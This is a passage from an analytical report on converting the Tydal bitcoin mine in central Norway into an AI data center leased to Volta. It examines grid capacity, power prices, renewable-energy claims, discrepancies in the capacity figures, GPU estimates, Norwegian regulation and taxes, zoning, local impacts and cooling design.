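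In Bitdeer's August announcement, Bryhni says the site has "dual grid connectivity", which presumably means that power can reach the campus by two routes. If so, the computers could keep running when a line breaks, a transformer fails, or the grid company takes one route out of service for maintenance.

The protection depends on details missing from the announcement. Each route must be able to carry the full load alone. If each could carry only 90 MW, losing one would shut down half of a 180 MW campus. The routes also need to be separate for as much of their length as possible, because lines that start at the same substation can fail together when it does, and lines on the same row of pylons can go down in the same storm.

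Even two good connections don't protect the campus from a regional blackout, a brief voltage dip across the whole network, an order from Statnett for large users to cut their consumption, or a fault in the campus's own switchgear. Tydal's batteries are meant to cover some of these cases. Bryhni told Viseth that the data center could draw less power when the grid is under strain, for example by switching to batteries. He presented this as a service to the grid, but a tenant should still find out whether the connection agreement requires it.

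A tenant or lender can settle most of these points with two documents. The connection agreement shows how much of the 180 MW is guaranteed and how much the grid company may interrupt. A single-line diagram, the standard drawing of an electrical supply, shows where the two routes begin, what each can carry and which equipment they share.

### Annual energy use and the comparison with Trondheim

A megawatt measures the rate of energy use, so annual use in megawatt-hours is the average load in megawatts multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. At full load all year, the halls leased to Volta (133 MW) would use 1.17 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh), and the whole campus (180 MW) would use 1.58 TWh. Actual use will be somewhat lower, since no data center runs at full load every hour and the halls will take time to fill.

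Norway's nearly 90 data centers used 2.79 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 2% of the country's electricity consumption, according to Kayser-Bril's *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society*. Tydal at full load would use 57% as much. NVE, the Norwegian energy directorate, expected the industry to use 6.0 TWh in 2030, according to the Norwegian Government's strategy, and Tydal could account for about a quarter of that.

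Connected capacity is a poor guide to energy use. The 800 MW connected in November would use 7.0 TWh a year at full load, two and a half times what the data centers used in 2025. Some of that capacity is new, and many data centers draw much less power than they are allowed to.

Evertiq reports that Bryhni compared the campus's electricity use to half of Trondheim's. For that to be true over a year, Trondheim would have to use about 3.2 TWh, or roughly 14,700 kWh for each of its 215,000 or so inhabitants. That is believable for a cold city that heats many of its homes with electricity. The national average, calculated using Kayser-Bril's percentage, is higher, at around 25,000 kWh per person, but it includes aluminum smelters and other heavy industry that Trondheim mostly lacks.

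The comparison is therefore plausible for the completed campus at full load. Volta's halls alone would use a little over a third as much power as the city. The campus's consumption would also be smaller relative to Trondheim's on a cold winter morning, when the city's demand is far above its average.

### Price areas and the cost of power in central Norway

The Nordic power market is divided into price areas, each with its own wholesale price. Norway has five, including NO3 in central Norway, where Tydal is located, and NO2 in the southwest. Traders move power from cheaper areas to more expensive ones until the prices match, but if the lines between two areas fill up first, their prices remain different.

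The gap can be very large. These are rounded annual averages in euros per MWh (10 euros per MWh is 1 euro cent per kWh), before grid charges and taxes:

| Year | Central Norway (NO3) | Southwestern Norway (NO2) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 40 | about 210 | about 235 |
| 2024 | about 30 | about 50 | about 80 |

In 2022 Russia's cuts in gas deliveries drove up German electricity prices. Prices in southwestern Norway also rose, because undersea cables link it directly to Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. Central Norway has no such cables and trades mainly with northern Norway and northern Sweden, which have plenty of hydropower and wind and few people. The lines leading south were too small to carry the surplus.

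At average 2024 prices, a year's power for Volta's halls would cost about 35 million euros in NO3, compared with about 93 million in Germany. Volta pays for the electricity, so Bitdeer gains little directly from the difference. A low price can still make the site easier to lease, though the annual saving of about 58 million euros is small compared with Volta's $10 billion computing contract.

Power in central Norway may not stay this cheap. New demand could absorb the surplus. Statnett forecasts that Nordic data centers will use 28 TWh a year by 2030, or 5% of all demand in the region, up from 8 TWh in 2024, according to Argus' *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026). Stronger lines to the south would also raise prices in NO3, because producers there could sell more of their power to buyers who pay more. A dry year can raise prices temporarily, because the reservoirs hold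 less water.

*Hvem tar kraften* (2025), by De Facto, a Norwegian research center for trade unions, gives a bleaker forecast. It concludes that Norway's solid power surplus will become a solid deficit if the authorities keep allocating capacity as they do now, and it singles out data centers and producers of hydrogen and ammonia as large recipients. A move toward a deficit is credible, but its size depends on how many of those projects get built and how much power they then use. The 2025 consumption figures suggest that demand will be lower than the reservations imply.

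For Tydal, a rise of 10 euros per MWh would add about 12 million euros a year to the cost of running Volta's halls.

### The claim of 100% renewable power

Bitdeer says that Tydal runs on "100% renewable energy", and its chief financial officer, Michael Potter, says the site uses only carbon-free power. Companies use phrases like these for three different arrangements.

A claim about physical supply depends on which power plants feed the grid, and Tydal is in a strong position to make one. Wind and hydropower produce 99% of Norway's electricity, as Kayser-Bril reports, and the site lies among hydropower stations. But the 99% excludes imports, and electricity from all sources mixes on the grid. Without a private line from a power station, no customer can show that its electricity came only from the local river.

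Renewable energy certificates are sold separately from the electricity itself. A producer in Europe can receive a guarantee of origin for each MWh of renewable power and sell that guarantee to a customer in another country. The buyer can then call its consumption renewable, and nobody else may count the same MWh. Norwegian producers have sold many of their guarantees abroad. As a result, under the official disclosure rules, a Norwegian company that buys no guarantees has in recent years had to report that its power comes largely from fossil fuels and nuclear plants, even if it is located next to a hydroelectric dam.

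A company can also sign a power purchase agreement, which is a long-term contract with a particular producer. The contract can fix the price for years. If it helps finance a new wind farm or hydropower station, it also adds renewable supply, while buying certificates from an old dam adds hardly any.

Bitdeer's announcement supports only the physical claim, because it mentions local hydropower but no guarantees of origin, power purchase agreement or supplier. Volta or its customer may hold certificates, but neither has announced any. Until one of the companies does, this report can accurately say only that Tydal draws on a grid supplied almost entirely by renewable sources.

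The missing guarantees of origin would not be expensive. Volta's halls would need about 1.17 million a year at full load. At an illustrative price of 1 euro each, they would cost about 1.17 million euros, or about half of one percent of the first full year's rent. A tenant that wants to report renewable power in its own accounts should ask for proof that the guarantees were bought and canceled in its name, so that no one can use them again.

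## Reading the capacity figures of 121, 133, 180 and 225 megawatts

Published capacity figures for Tydal range from 121 MW to 225 MW. Some are for the computers alone, and others are for the whole building. Some cover only Volta's halls, and the largest is for the bitcoin mine that the AI data center is replacing.

| Figure | What it covers | Type of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 121 MW | Volta's four halls | IT |
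| 133 MW | Volta's four halls | Gross (Bitdeer's estimate) |
| 47 MW | Two later halls | Gross |
| 180 MW | All six halls | Gross |
| 175 MW | The mining halls completed in 2025 | Electrical capacity for mining |
| 225 MW | The 2025 mining halls plus 50 MW of other mining capacity | Electrical capacity for mining |

### Volta's halls and the whole campus

The ratio of 133 MW to 121 MW matches Bitdeer's advertised PUE of 1.1, but operators usually report PUE as an annual average, while the power supply has to cover the worst hour, typically on a hot day when the cooling works hardest. If overhead rose to 15% in that hour, 133 MW would support only about 116 MW of computers, 5 MW less than Volta is renting. Nvidia explains in its planning guide for AI data centers that, within a fixed site limit, any power saved on cooling is available for computing, and any extra power used for cooling leaves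 less for computing.

The two later halls bring the total to 180 MW. In a table published on 10 August, Bitdeer (2026) divides the campus into two phases of 66.5 MW for Volta and a third phase of 47 MW. The table gives no IT capacity for the third phase. At the same PUE, it would be about 43 MW, for a campus total of about 164 MW of IT capacity.

The press reported the 180 MW figure first, from the conversion contract in March. It appears in Datacenter Forum's *Tydal Data Center and DCI to develop 180 MW AI data center* (2026). In August, most coverage of the lease used 121 MW instead. The Block described this as AI computing capacity, and The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* called it "critical IT capacity". 24/7 Wall St. was still using 121 MW in November. w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026) gave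 both 121 MW and 133 MW and labeled each correctly.

Stanciuc less precisely called Tydal "a 121-megawatt campus", although the article later specifies that the figure refers to IT capacity. A reader comparing that phrase with the March headline could conclude that the project had shrunk by a third.

Another figure, 134 MW, is easy to confuse with 133 MW, the gross capacity of Volta's halls. It is the combined capacity of Bitdeer's mining containers at Tydal and Molde in early 2024, and the similarity is a coincidence.

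### The missing 45 MW

In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Bitdeer (2025) listed 225 MW of electrical capacity at Tydal, all of it online. On 14 May 2026, Bitdeer (2026) split this into 50 MW and 175 MW and marked both parts for conversion. The 175 MW is the water-cooled expansion completed in 2025. The 50 MW is almost certainly the older mine, because 50 MW plus the 84 MW listed for Molde equals the 2024 figure of 134 MW.

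Also on 14 May, Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, Haris Basit, said in the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the conversion would deliver 180 MW of gross capacity, so the company published both totals on the same day. Its monthly update of 18 June (Bitdeer, 2026) still listed 225 MW, almost three months after the company signed the 180 MW construction contract. The August table lists 180 MW without explaining the change.

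Between the June and August tables, Bitdeer's worldwide online capacity fell by exactly the missing 45 MW, from 1,797 MW to 1,752 MW, and no other online site changed size. The only addition to its list of future projects was a 21.7 MW data center in Malaysia, so the 45 MW did not move to another site.

Bitdeer may have left the older mine out of the AI project. In a release about its first GB200 computers, an earlier Nvidia system, Bitdeer listed a 175 MW facility in Tydal among its AI data centers, which suggests that the plan once covered only the newer halls. But subtracting the older mine's 50 MW from 225 MW leaves 175 MW, which is 5 MW less than the 180 MW figure. This explanation also conflicts with the May table, which marked the older capacity for conversion.

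The grid connection is a better match, since Digi.no reported that the site had secured 180 MW. If the mine could use another 45 MW only when the grid had spare capacity, Bitdeer could have counted that power for mining but could not promise it to an AI tenant. This explanation is weaker if Digi.no was repeating the planned size of the campus, as it may have been, instead of a figure from the connection agreement.

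Alternatively, Bitdeer may be holding some equipment in reserve. The new total of 180 megawatts is exactly four-fifths of the old 225, as it would be if the site had five equal transformers and kept one as a spare. Bitdeer has not published an equipment list that would confirm this.

The definition could also have changed, with 225 MW describing what the electrical equipment could carry and 180 MW what the campus is designed to draw. Bitdeer reported using 2,537,000 MWh in the second quarter of 2026, an average of about 1,160 MW, or only 65% of the capacity it listed as online in June. Leaving out Tydal, where it was removing the rigs, raises the share only to about 74%. The 225 MW figure may therefore never have measured the mine's actual use.

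No published source establishes the cause of the 180 MW figure. A grid connection limit seems most likely, because it would give exactly 180 MW regardless of the equipment on site. The connection agreement would show whether this is right.

The 45 MW difference in gross capacity affects the site's value. With a PUE of 1.1, it would support about 41 MW of computers, which would bring in nearly $100 million a year at Volta's average rent.

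### How many GPUs could fit

Dividing the IT capacity by the power of one rack gives an upper limit on the number of racks. If each Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws 200 kilowatts (kW), 121 MW would supply 605 racks, or 43,560 GPU packages.

The 200 kW is a round number, and published figures vary, partly because operators can choose how much power the GPUs may use. Nvidia's planning guide allows 227 kW per rack at the highest setting, MaxP. A lower setting, MaxQ, gives the most computing per watt. Hashrate Index puts MaxP at about 230 kW and MaxQ at about 190 kW. GIGABYTE's product page, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, gives a maximum of 240 kW.

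Most of the gap between the settings probably comes from the GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the power limit of each GPU by 500 watts, to 2,300 watts. Across 72 packages, that adds 36 kW.

| Power per rack | Basis | Racks in 121 MW | GPU packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 kW | Hashrate Index, MaxQ | 636 | 45,792 |
| 200 kW | Round number | 605 | 43,560 |
| 227 kW | Nvidia, MaxP | 533 | 38,376 |
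| 240 kW | GIGABYTE, maximum | 504 | 36,288 |

All four rows overstate what Volta can install because they assign every kilowatt to the GPU racks. The halls also need power for switches to connect the racks, storage for data and saved copies of models, and ordinary servers to manage the work. Designers also keep some power spare so that a brief peak or a failed component doesn't overload the supply. Nvidia tells its customers to subtract the network's power before counting rack positions.

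Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a more realistic ratio. Supermicro, which builds AI servers, allots 5 MW to a standard block of 16 racks with 1,152 GPUs, or about 312 kW per rack. The racks themselves need 227 kW each, about 3.6 MW in total, which leaves 27% of the block's power for everything else. Volta's 121 MW would supply 24 complete blocks, with 27,648 GPUs. If Supermicro's 5 MW includes cooling, it should be compared with the gross capacity of 133 MW, which would supply 26 complete blocks, with 29,952 GPUs.

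Bitdeer's plans in Malaysia provide a rough check. Its August table lists a data center in Johor Bahru with 21.7 MW of IT capacity for 128 racks of the GB300 NVL72, the generation before Vera Rubin. That is about 170 kW per rack, including supporting equipment. TweakTown's *AI servers of the future* gives 132 kW for a GB200 rack alone, so supporting equipment would add about 28%. Adding 28% to Vera Rubin's 227 kW per rack gives room for about 415 racks at Tydal, or 29,900 GPUs. A GB300 rack uses somewhat more power than a GB200 rack, so the true allowance is probably smaller and the number of GPUs higher.

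Volta's halls would therefore probably hold about 28,000 to 30,000 GPU packages in roughly 400 racks, about two-thirds of what the simple calculation at 200 kW gives. If Bitdeer fills the two later halls the same way, the whole campus would hold about 40,000.

Volta could fit more GPUs by limiting the power each one uses. Nvidia advertises up to 40% more GPUs within the same site limit for data centers that use its power-management software and are designed for cooling water at 45°C. That increase, Nvidia's best case, would raise the estimate to about 39,000 to 42,000 GPUs. The gain is smaller for training models than for answering users' requests, because training leaves less power unused. The building would also need enough floor space, cooling and network capacity for the additional racks from the start.

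The number of GPUs also depends on the chip. Basit said in May that the site would support both GB300 and Vera Rubin. At the Johor Bahru ratio, 121 MW would supply about 51,000 GB300 GPUs, but each would do less work than a Vera Rubin GPU. Tom's Hardware calls the Vera Rubin rack NVL144, a name that can mislead because it counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Counted that way, the same 30,000 packages would be 60,000 GPUs.

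These differences affect any estimate of what the AI lab is paying. If Volta's $10 billion contract covered only Tydal and ran for six years, the price would be about $6.30 per GPU-hour with 30,000 GPUs, or $4.40 with 43,560. The Energy Mag reports that only part of the service will come from Tydal, in which case both estimates are too high.

### How to read an announced data-center size

1. Find out whether the figure is IT or gross capacity. To convert gross to IT, divide by the PUE. If the company hasn't published one, try a low and a high value: 100 MW gross supports 91 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.1 but only 71 MW at 1.4.

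2. Check which buildings the figure covers. It may refer to one tenant's halls, the whole campus or all the company's sites.

3. Check what already exists. Bitdeer's August table lists Tydal under "online" capacity because the site has power, although its AI halls were unfinished. A Datacenter Forum headline about Applied Digital in Finland is much further from a working data center, with "up to 1 GW of potential power capacity".

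4. Add up the parts and compare the total with earlier announcements. If capacity has disappeared, see whether it has moved to another site before assuming that the project has shrunk.

5. To estimate the number of GPUs, divide the IT capacity by the power per rack including supporting equipment, then multiply by the GPUs in each rack. For Vera Rubin NVL72, about 300 kW per rack is a sensible starting point, so 100 MW of IT capacity would supply about 333 racks and 24,000 GPUs. For any other system, start again with that system's figures.

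## Getting permission, tax treatment and local consent

An owner who replaces mining rigs with AI computers can keep the same plot and grid connection, but Norwegian politicians see the two uses differently. In November 2026 the digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said most people would agree that a data center is useful to society if it keeps health data and tax services running, and that a cryptocurrency mine is not. He admitted that it was hard to draw the line between them, as Tveitdal reported in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (2026).

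So far the distinction between bitcoin mines and other commercial data centers has had little legal effect in Norway. Both register under the same rules, pay the same electricity tax and need the same kind of zoning.

### Norway's unfinished ban on new mines

Since 1 January 2025, commercial data-center operators have had to register with the authorities before starting up. By 5 January 2026, 88 centers had registered, according to *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (Stortinget, 2026), a Norwegian parliamentary committee report. At eight of them, mining used between 30% and 100% of the electricity. In August, *Krypto-krasj på Stortinget* (Kristiansen, 2026) reported nine operators mining at 13 centers. The higher number may include centers that mine only a little, so the difference doesn't prove that more centers had started mining.

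The authorities can use registration to identify mines but cannot refuse to register them. In 2024 every party on the responsible parliamentary committee except the Liberals agreed that mining used a lot of power and created little value. Parliament then asked the government to study a ban in time for the 2025 budget, but the government missed the deadline. Its June 2025 data-center strategy included a "temporary prohibition" on new centers that mainly mine cryptocurrency, according to *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

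On 12 March 2026 parliament went further and asked the government to propose a ban on new mining centers, as the law firm Schjødt explains in *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*. The government still had not done so by mid-August, according to Kristiansen's *Krypto-forbud står i stampe* (2026).

Licensing may now achieve the same result. In July Micaelsen's predecessor, Karianne Tung, rejected a licensing system for data centers in an interview with Digi.no (*Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre*, 2026). She warned that it could break the rules of the European Economic Area, which ties Norway to the EU's single market. Micaelsen took over in September, and on 9 November the ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) announced in *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026) that the government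 aimed to introduce licenses after all. The criteria are due in the autumn of 2027. Norway's News in English reports that mining centers are unlikely to qualify.

On 3 December five parties with 140 of the 169 seats in parliament agreed on a wider package. Sævold (2026), in *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget*, reproduces the text. Much of it asks the government to study new rules, including:

- a national licensing system, drawing on experience from Finland and other countries;
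- a duty for data centers to build, finance or free up power to cover their growing demand, with 2027 as the target;
- a fee for large unused grid reservations, by 1 January 2028;
- reports to the authorities on a center's owners, subcontractors and customers, and on what the computing is used for.

The package leaves out the halt to new data centers that the Center Party and the Christian Democrats had demanded, according to *Fra hasteforslag om datasenterstans til forlik* (Sævold, 2026). Sævold writes that the parties voted for the package on 3 December, while *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans* (Teige, 2026) gives 11 December as the provisional date for parliament to consider it. The 3 December vote was probably in committee. Parties with 83% of the seats support the package, so parliament will almost certainly approve it.

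Tydal is an existing site, so a license for new centers might never apply to it. But politicians are also discussing intervention in existing centers, as the title of Nejad's *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre* (2026) indicates. The reporting duty could apply to Tydal sooner. Bryhni, its chairman, is not allowed to name the AI lab in public, but confidentiality clauses usually exempt information that a company must by law give the authorities.

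An AI center serving an American company is also a difficult case for a test of usefulness to society. Norway doesn't yet rank applicants for grid capacity by such a test. Committee members from three parties complained in Stortinget's report that only available power and project maturity count. Since a rule change in June 2026, Denmark has sorted applicants into four categories by what they will use the power for, and ordinary data centers normally go last, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026).

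### Electricity tax in Norway and its neighbors

Norwegian data centers and bitcoin mines both pay the general electricity tax of 7.13 øre (about 0.75 US cents) per kWh. A letter from finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, printed in Stortinget's *Dokument 8:105 S (2025-2026)* (2026), explains how they came to pay the same rate.

In 2016 Norway introduced a reduced electricity tax rate for data centers drawing more than 5 MW, to attract large international companies. It lowered the threshold to 0.5 MW the next year. In the 2019 budget, Parliament voted to exclude mining from the reduced rate. When the tax authorities tried to implement the exclusion, objectors doubted that electricity used for mining could be separated from the rest of a data center's use, and feared that taxing it differently would count as illegal state aid. Parliament dropped the exclusion. In 2023 Norway abolished the reduced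 rate for all data centers, because the government considered limiting support for mining more important than keeping the tax break.

The same tax would take a much larger share of revenue from a mine than from an AI data center. For a site drawing 133 MW all year, like the halls leased to Volta, the tax would be about 83 million kroner, or $8.7 million. That is 14% of what the example mine would earn at December's hashprice. If the tax came on top of the 4 cents per kWh assumed for the mine's power, it would take more than half of the $15 million left after electricity. It would equal about 0.5% of what Volta's customer would pay a year under the reported contract.

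The Center Party has proposed studying a higher rate for data centers. Stoltenberg opposed it, arguing that no other business pays more than the general rate, that "data center" is hard to define, and that nobody has identified a market failure to justify the tax.

Sweden's normal electricity tax in 2026 is about 36 öre per kWh, around five times Norway's, with a discount in much of the north. Even with that discount, the tax would take more than half of the 5.3 US cents that a fairly modern mine earned per kWh in early December. Swedish data centers, including mines, paid only 0.6 öre per kWh until they lost their reduced rate on 1 July 2023. Finland's government planned to end its own low rate for data centers in July 2026, which would raise the tax from 0.05 to 2.24 euro cents per kWh. Iceland's main restriction on mining has come from the state-owned power company Landsvirkjun, which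 stopped accepting new mining customers in December 2021.

Swedish tax therefore gives a miner a strong reason to convert or close, since an AI tenant can afford a charge that a mine can't. Norwegian policy gives a weaker reason because Parliament's March resolution covers only new mines, although a 2025 proposal in Parliament would also have had the government start winding down existing ones. Bitdeer was already planning the conversion in October 2025, five months before the resolution, and the difference between AI rent and mining income is enough to explain its choice.

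The rules may make conversion harder to reverse. A Norwegian owner who removes the rigs and later loses the AI tenant might need a license to start mining again, and would probably not get one.

### Zoning, building permits and noise

Under the Planning and Building Act, Norwegian municipalities decide whether and where a data center can be built, according to *Norway and Data centres* by the law firm BAHR. The municipality first sets aside land for business in its overall plan, then adopts a detailed zoning plan with conditions for buildings, roads and drainage.

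The Norwegian government's guide for municipalities, *Etablering av datasenter*, places data centers in the zoning category "other business". A zoning plan can control the type of building and even ban containers, but it can't regulate the activity inside. To enforce a ban on mining, a municipality would have to inspect the contents of the servers, which planning law doesn't authorize. An owner whose plan already allows a data center should therefore not need new zoning to switch from mining to AI.

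The act separately requires a building permit application for new buildings, major alterations, changes of use and significant changes in how a building operates. A new hall or a large outdoor cooling plant normally needs a permit, while new computers in an existing hall may not. The municipality has to judge the cases in between. An owner should get the municipality's answer in writing before promising a tenant a handover date.

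Noise needs to be assessed again even if the building doesn't change. Neighbors often complain about fans and cooling equipment, and the noise limits depend on the local plan. For industry that runs around the clock, Norway's planning guideline recommends an average of no more than about 55 decibels outside homes, with a limit of about 45 at night. Liquid cooling removes many of the small fans inside the halls but still needs outdoor equipment to release the heat. Backup generators, which few mines have, add noise whenever staff test them.

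A municipality that owns the land has more control, because it can set conditions in the sale or lease. The guide recommends a buy-back clause, since some municipalities sold land for a large data center with many jobs but got a bitcoin mine with very few. Others deliberately accepted miners, and say that the capital, infrastructure and skills they built up were later useful to other businesses. Tydal now looks like one of them.

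An owner who needs new zoning faces more risk. Røyrvik, another small municipality in Trøndelag, changed a zoning plan in March 2025 to allow a data center. An appeal overturned the decision because the municipality had not properly examined how the site would affect nearby homes and cabins. The plan returned to the council that December, according to Røyrvik kommune's *Planendring reguleringsplan Storhaugen* (2025).

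### What the authorities approved at Tydal

On 21 June 2018, Tydal's council adopted the zoning plan for the Kirkvollen industrial area, where the data center stands. The municipality had proposed the plan itself (Grefstad 2018, *Detaljreguleringsplan for Kirkvollen industriområde*). Bitdeer's AI conversion therefore began on land that had been zoned for industry three years before the data center opened.

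The expansion also needed a national license for its cables and transformers, which NVE (2025) granted on 28 March 2025 for an increase from 40 MW to 180 MW. NVE considered the effects on the surroundings too limited to require a public consultation. It expected little effect on reindeer herding, farming or forestry, and no more noise from the electrical equipment than the zoning plan already allowed.

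According to the license, once the local grid company, Tensio, has upgraded its equipment, Tydal can draw 100 MW on ordinary terms and another 80 MW that Tensio may disconnect. Until then, Tensio may disconnect the entire supply.

Volta's four halls need 133 MW. Even if Bitdeer gave them all 100 MW of the firm capacity, the other 33 MW, a quarter of their supply and enough to run about 30 MW of computers, would be interruptible. Unless the grid company, Tensio, has improved the terms since March 2025, it has not guaranteed enough power to run the halls Volta is renting at full load.

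The license also largely explains why Bitdeer's figure for Tydal fell from 225 MW to 180 MW. Bitdeer listed the two parts of the mine at 50 MW and 175 MW, and NVE's figures of 40 MW and 140 MW are exactly four-fifths of those. The older part had 20 transformers rated at 2.5 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each, or 50 MVA in total, and the new transformers total about 170 MVA. Bitdeer therefore seems to have listed roughly what its transformers could carry, while 180 MW is the load that Tensio accepted.

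### Jobs and tax income

Evertiq reports that Tydal municipality expects the data center to bring more than 100 permanent jobs, plus work in related services. Jens Arne Kvello, a local leader from the Center Party, said that rural municipalities usually have to offer support to attract a business, but that the opposite happened here. His party demanded a national halt to new data centers the same autumn.

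About 50 people already work at the site, so a total of 100 jobs would mean an increase of about 50, including customers' staff. One hundred jobs is a lot for a municipality of 770 people, though some of the new workers may live elsewhere.

A total of 100 jobs is plausible for a site this size. Keeping one position staffed day and night takes five or six employees, allowing for holidays and illness. Ten such positions for guards, electricians and technicians would need about 55 people, leaving 45 for daytime maintenance, hardware replacement and administration. At the Fetsund site of Stack, a data-center operator, guard duty alone accounts for around 60 full-time jobs, according to the government guide. Google has forecast about 100 jobs at its data center in Skien, in southern Norway, where it reserved about 240 MW. Tydal's 100 jobs would be slightly more per megawatt.

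Local tax income is harder to estimate. Norwegian municipalities receive income tax from the people who live there, so a technician who commutes from another municipality pays no income tax to Tydal. The national government collects the company's profit tax. Municipalities can charge property tax of up to 0.7% on commercial buildings, but production equipment, which would include the expensive AI computers, is generally exempt. If the buildings were valued at 2 billion kroner, for example, the full rate would bring Tydal 14 million kroner a year, or about 18,000 per resident. That could matter more to the municipality's budget than the new jobs.

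### Power for industry and households

The main national objection is that data centers take electricity that other users need. Committee members from the Socialist Left, the Center Party and the Red Party warned in Stortinget's report that data centers could use 8 to 10 TWh a year by 2030, up from about 2 TWh. NVE expected growth of only 3.5 TWh over five years, and the consultancy Thema expected about 9 TWh. *Representantforslag 321 S*, a later proposal in Stortinget, argued that data centers must not displace existing industry. Households worry about their electricity bills, which could rise further if data centers cause a shortage.

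The Progress Party and the Liberals reply that Norway should build more power stations instead of restricting companies that create value. New stations would solve the problem in the long run, but they take years to plan and build, and Tydal's halls are due to open within months.

Converting the Tydal mine adds much less to Norway's electricity consumption than a new data center would, because the mine was already connected to the grid. But the mine could stop on a cold day when power was scarce, and at December's hashprice it might have closed altogether. At full load the campus would use as much electricity as roughly 100,000 Norwegian homes, and the 16-year lease makes this power much less likely to become available to anyone else.

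Critics also say that data centers create few jobs for the power they use. Tydal's 100 jobs come to 0.56 per megawatt, or about 63 per TWh of annual use. A site that only mines bitcoin employs even fewer people per TWh. But Norway's traditional power-intensive industry doesn't employ many either. Hydro's aluminum smelter at Sunndal uses roughly 6 TWh a year and has about 700 to 800 employees, around twice as many per TWh as Tydal would have. Aluminum production also supports jobs at suppliers and processing plants, so the full difference is probably larger.

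The business association Abelia told the committee that data centers are a new export industry that brings long-term investment and tax income to places losing population. Norsk datasenterindustri, the trade association, argued that licensing would create uncertainty and drive investors to Sweden and Denmark. Denmark's new priority rules have since weakened that argument. The environmental foundation ZERO also opposed licensing, saying it would add bureaucracy and treat grid customers unequally. A Liberal member cited all three groups in the committee's report.

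### Ownership, working conditions and nature

Tydal's owner, tenant and end customer are all foreign, and Bitdeer is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The Green Party's committee member wanted data centers to have Norwegian or European owners, and called uncertainty about owners and customers a democratic problem and a possible security risk.

According to Evertiq, Bryhni replied that international capital is important because AI data centers cost so much, and that Norwegians still sit on the board of Tydal Data Center. Those directors have some influence, but Bitdeer owns all the shares and can replace them. Abelia's argument that data centers strengthen Norway's digital sovereignty also fits Tydal poorly, because an American lab will control the AI models running there, even though Norwegian law applies to the building.

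Norway's News in English reports that data-center builders often use long chains of subcontractors, and that some subcontractors have broken Norwegian labor law. The article doesn't mention Tydal.

The clearest conflict over nature in Tydal is over Kirkvollstippen, a neighboring site that the municipality wants to develop for businesses that could use the center's waste heat. On 10 March 2025, the municipality's executive committee voted unanimously to put the zoning plan out for public comment. The case documents, published with Tydal kommune's *Annonse om kunngjøring og offentlig ettersyn* (2025), describe two areas of old spruce forest and three near-threatened species in the plan area. The municipal director called the environmental drawbacks considerable but smaller than the benefits of the location, and pointed out that the forest could be logged anyway.

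The municipality consulted two Sámi reindeer-herding districts, Saanti sijte and Gåebrien sijte, and reported an agreement with conditions. Others, including the residents' association in Neabyen, the nearest housing area, commented on the access road. One landowner also raised the handling of rainwater runoff from the data-center site.

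## Using the climate and designing the cooling

Volta's halls will give off up to 133 MW of heat, which the campus must remove continuously. Cold outside air makes this easier. But Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks can be cooled with warm water, so a cold site has a smaller advantage than it had with earlier computers.

### From the chip to the outside air

NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives the temperatures and the main parts of the cooling system. The heat travels through it in this order:

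1. A cold plate, a metal plate with narrow channels, sits on each processor. Coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. It is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze.
2. The rack loop carries the warmed coolant to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger.
3. In the heat exchanger, the coolant passes its heat through thin metal walls to the site's own water. The two liquids never mix, so dirt from the site's pipes can't clog the cold plates.
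4. The site loop carries the heat out of the building.
5. A dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans, releases the heat to the outside air, and the water flows back to collect more.

A rack drawing 227 kW needs nearly 6 liters of coolant a second if the coolant warms by 10°C. All 121 MW of computers would need about 3 cubic meters a second.

A site beside a river or lake can release its heat into the water instead of the air. The 133 MW from Volta's halls would warm a river flowing at 10 cubic meters a second by about 3°C. That is enough to affect fish, so an owner would need approval from the environmental authorities.

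Tydal's stated design is a closed loop with two independent water supplies. The same water circulates for years and the operator replaces only small losses, so dry coolers probably release the heat to the outside air. The second supply would let staff refill the loop after a leak even if the first supply failed. The pumps also need backup power, because a second water supply would not help if they stopped.

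A closed loop also saves water. NVIDIA estimates that conventional cooling towers, which work by evaporation, use about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year. For 121 MW, that would be about 1.2 million cubic meters a year. The saving matters less in Tydal, where water is plentiful, than in a dry region.

### What the mine can contribute

Published descriptions of Tydal's cooling conflict. In June 2023 Bitdeer's chief executive, Linghui Kong, called the planned expansion a "175MW immersion cooling datacenter", according to Datacenter Forum. By October 2025 Bitdeer was describing the finished halls as hydro-cooled. *Kartlegging av overskuddsenergi i Trøndelag* (Gjerstad, 2025) reports that Tydal Data Center, responding to a county survey on 4 November 2025, said it used air cooling and planned to switch to liquid-cooled servers during 2026. BingX's March 2026 news item, *Bitdeer’s Tydal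 site to be rebuilt*, lists immersion cooling as part of the new AI data center.

The 175 MW mining halls probably used water-cooled rigs. The best evidence is the October 2025 update, which describes a finished site, whereas the immersion claim began as a plan. The survey answer fits the older mine, which was probably air-cooled. It could also describe the newer halls if the respondent was thinking of the last step, where the water releases its heat to the air.

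The AI halls will very likely use direct-to-chip cooling, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks come with cold plates and pipes for it and the design has no immersion tanks. BingX probably took its reference to immersion cooling from the old description of the mine.

A water-cooled mine is a better starting point than one with immersion tanks or fans. The table compares a typical water-cooled mining hall with what Vera Rubin racks need.

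| Part | Water-cooled mining hall | AI hall |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | Part of each rig, and leave with it | Arrive with the racks |
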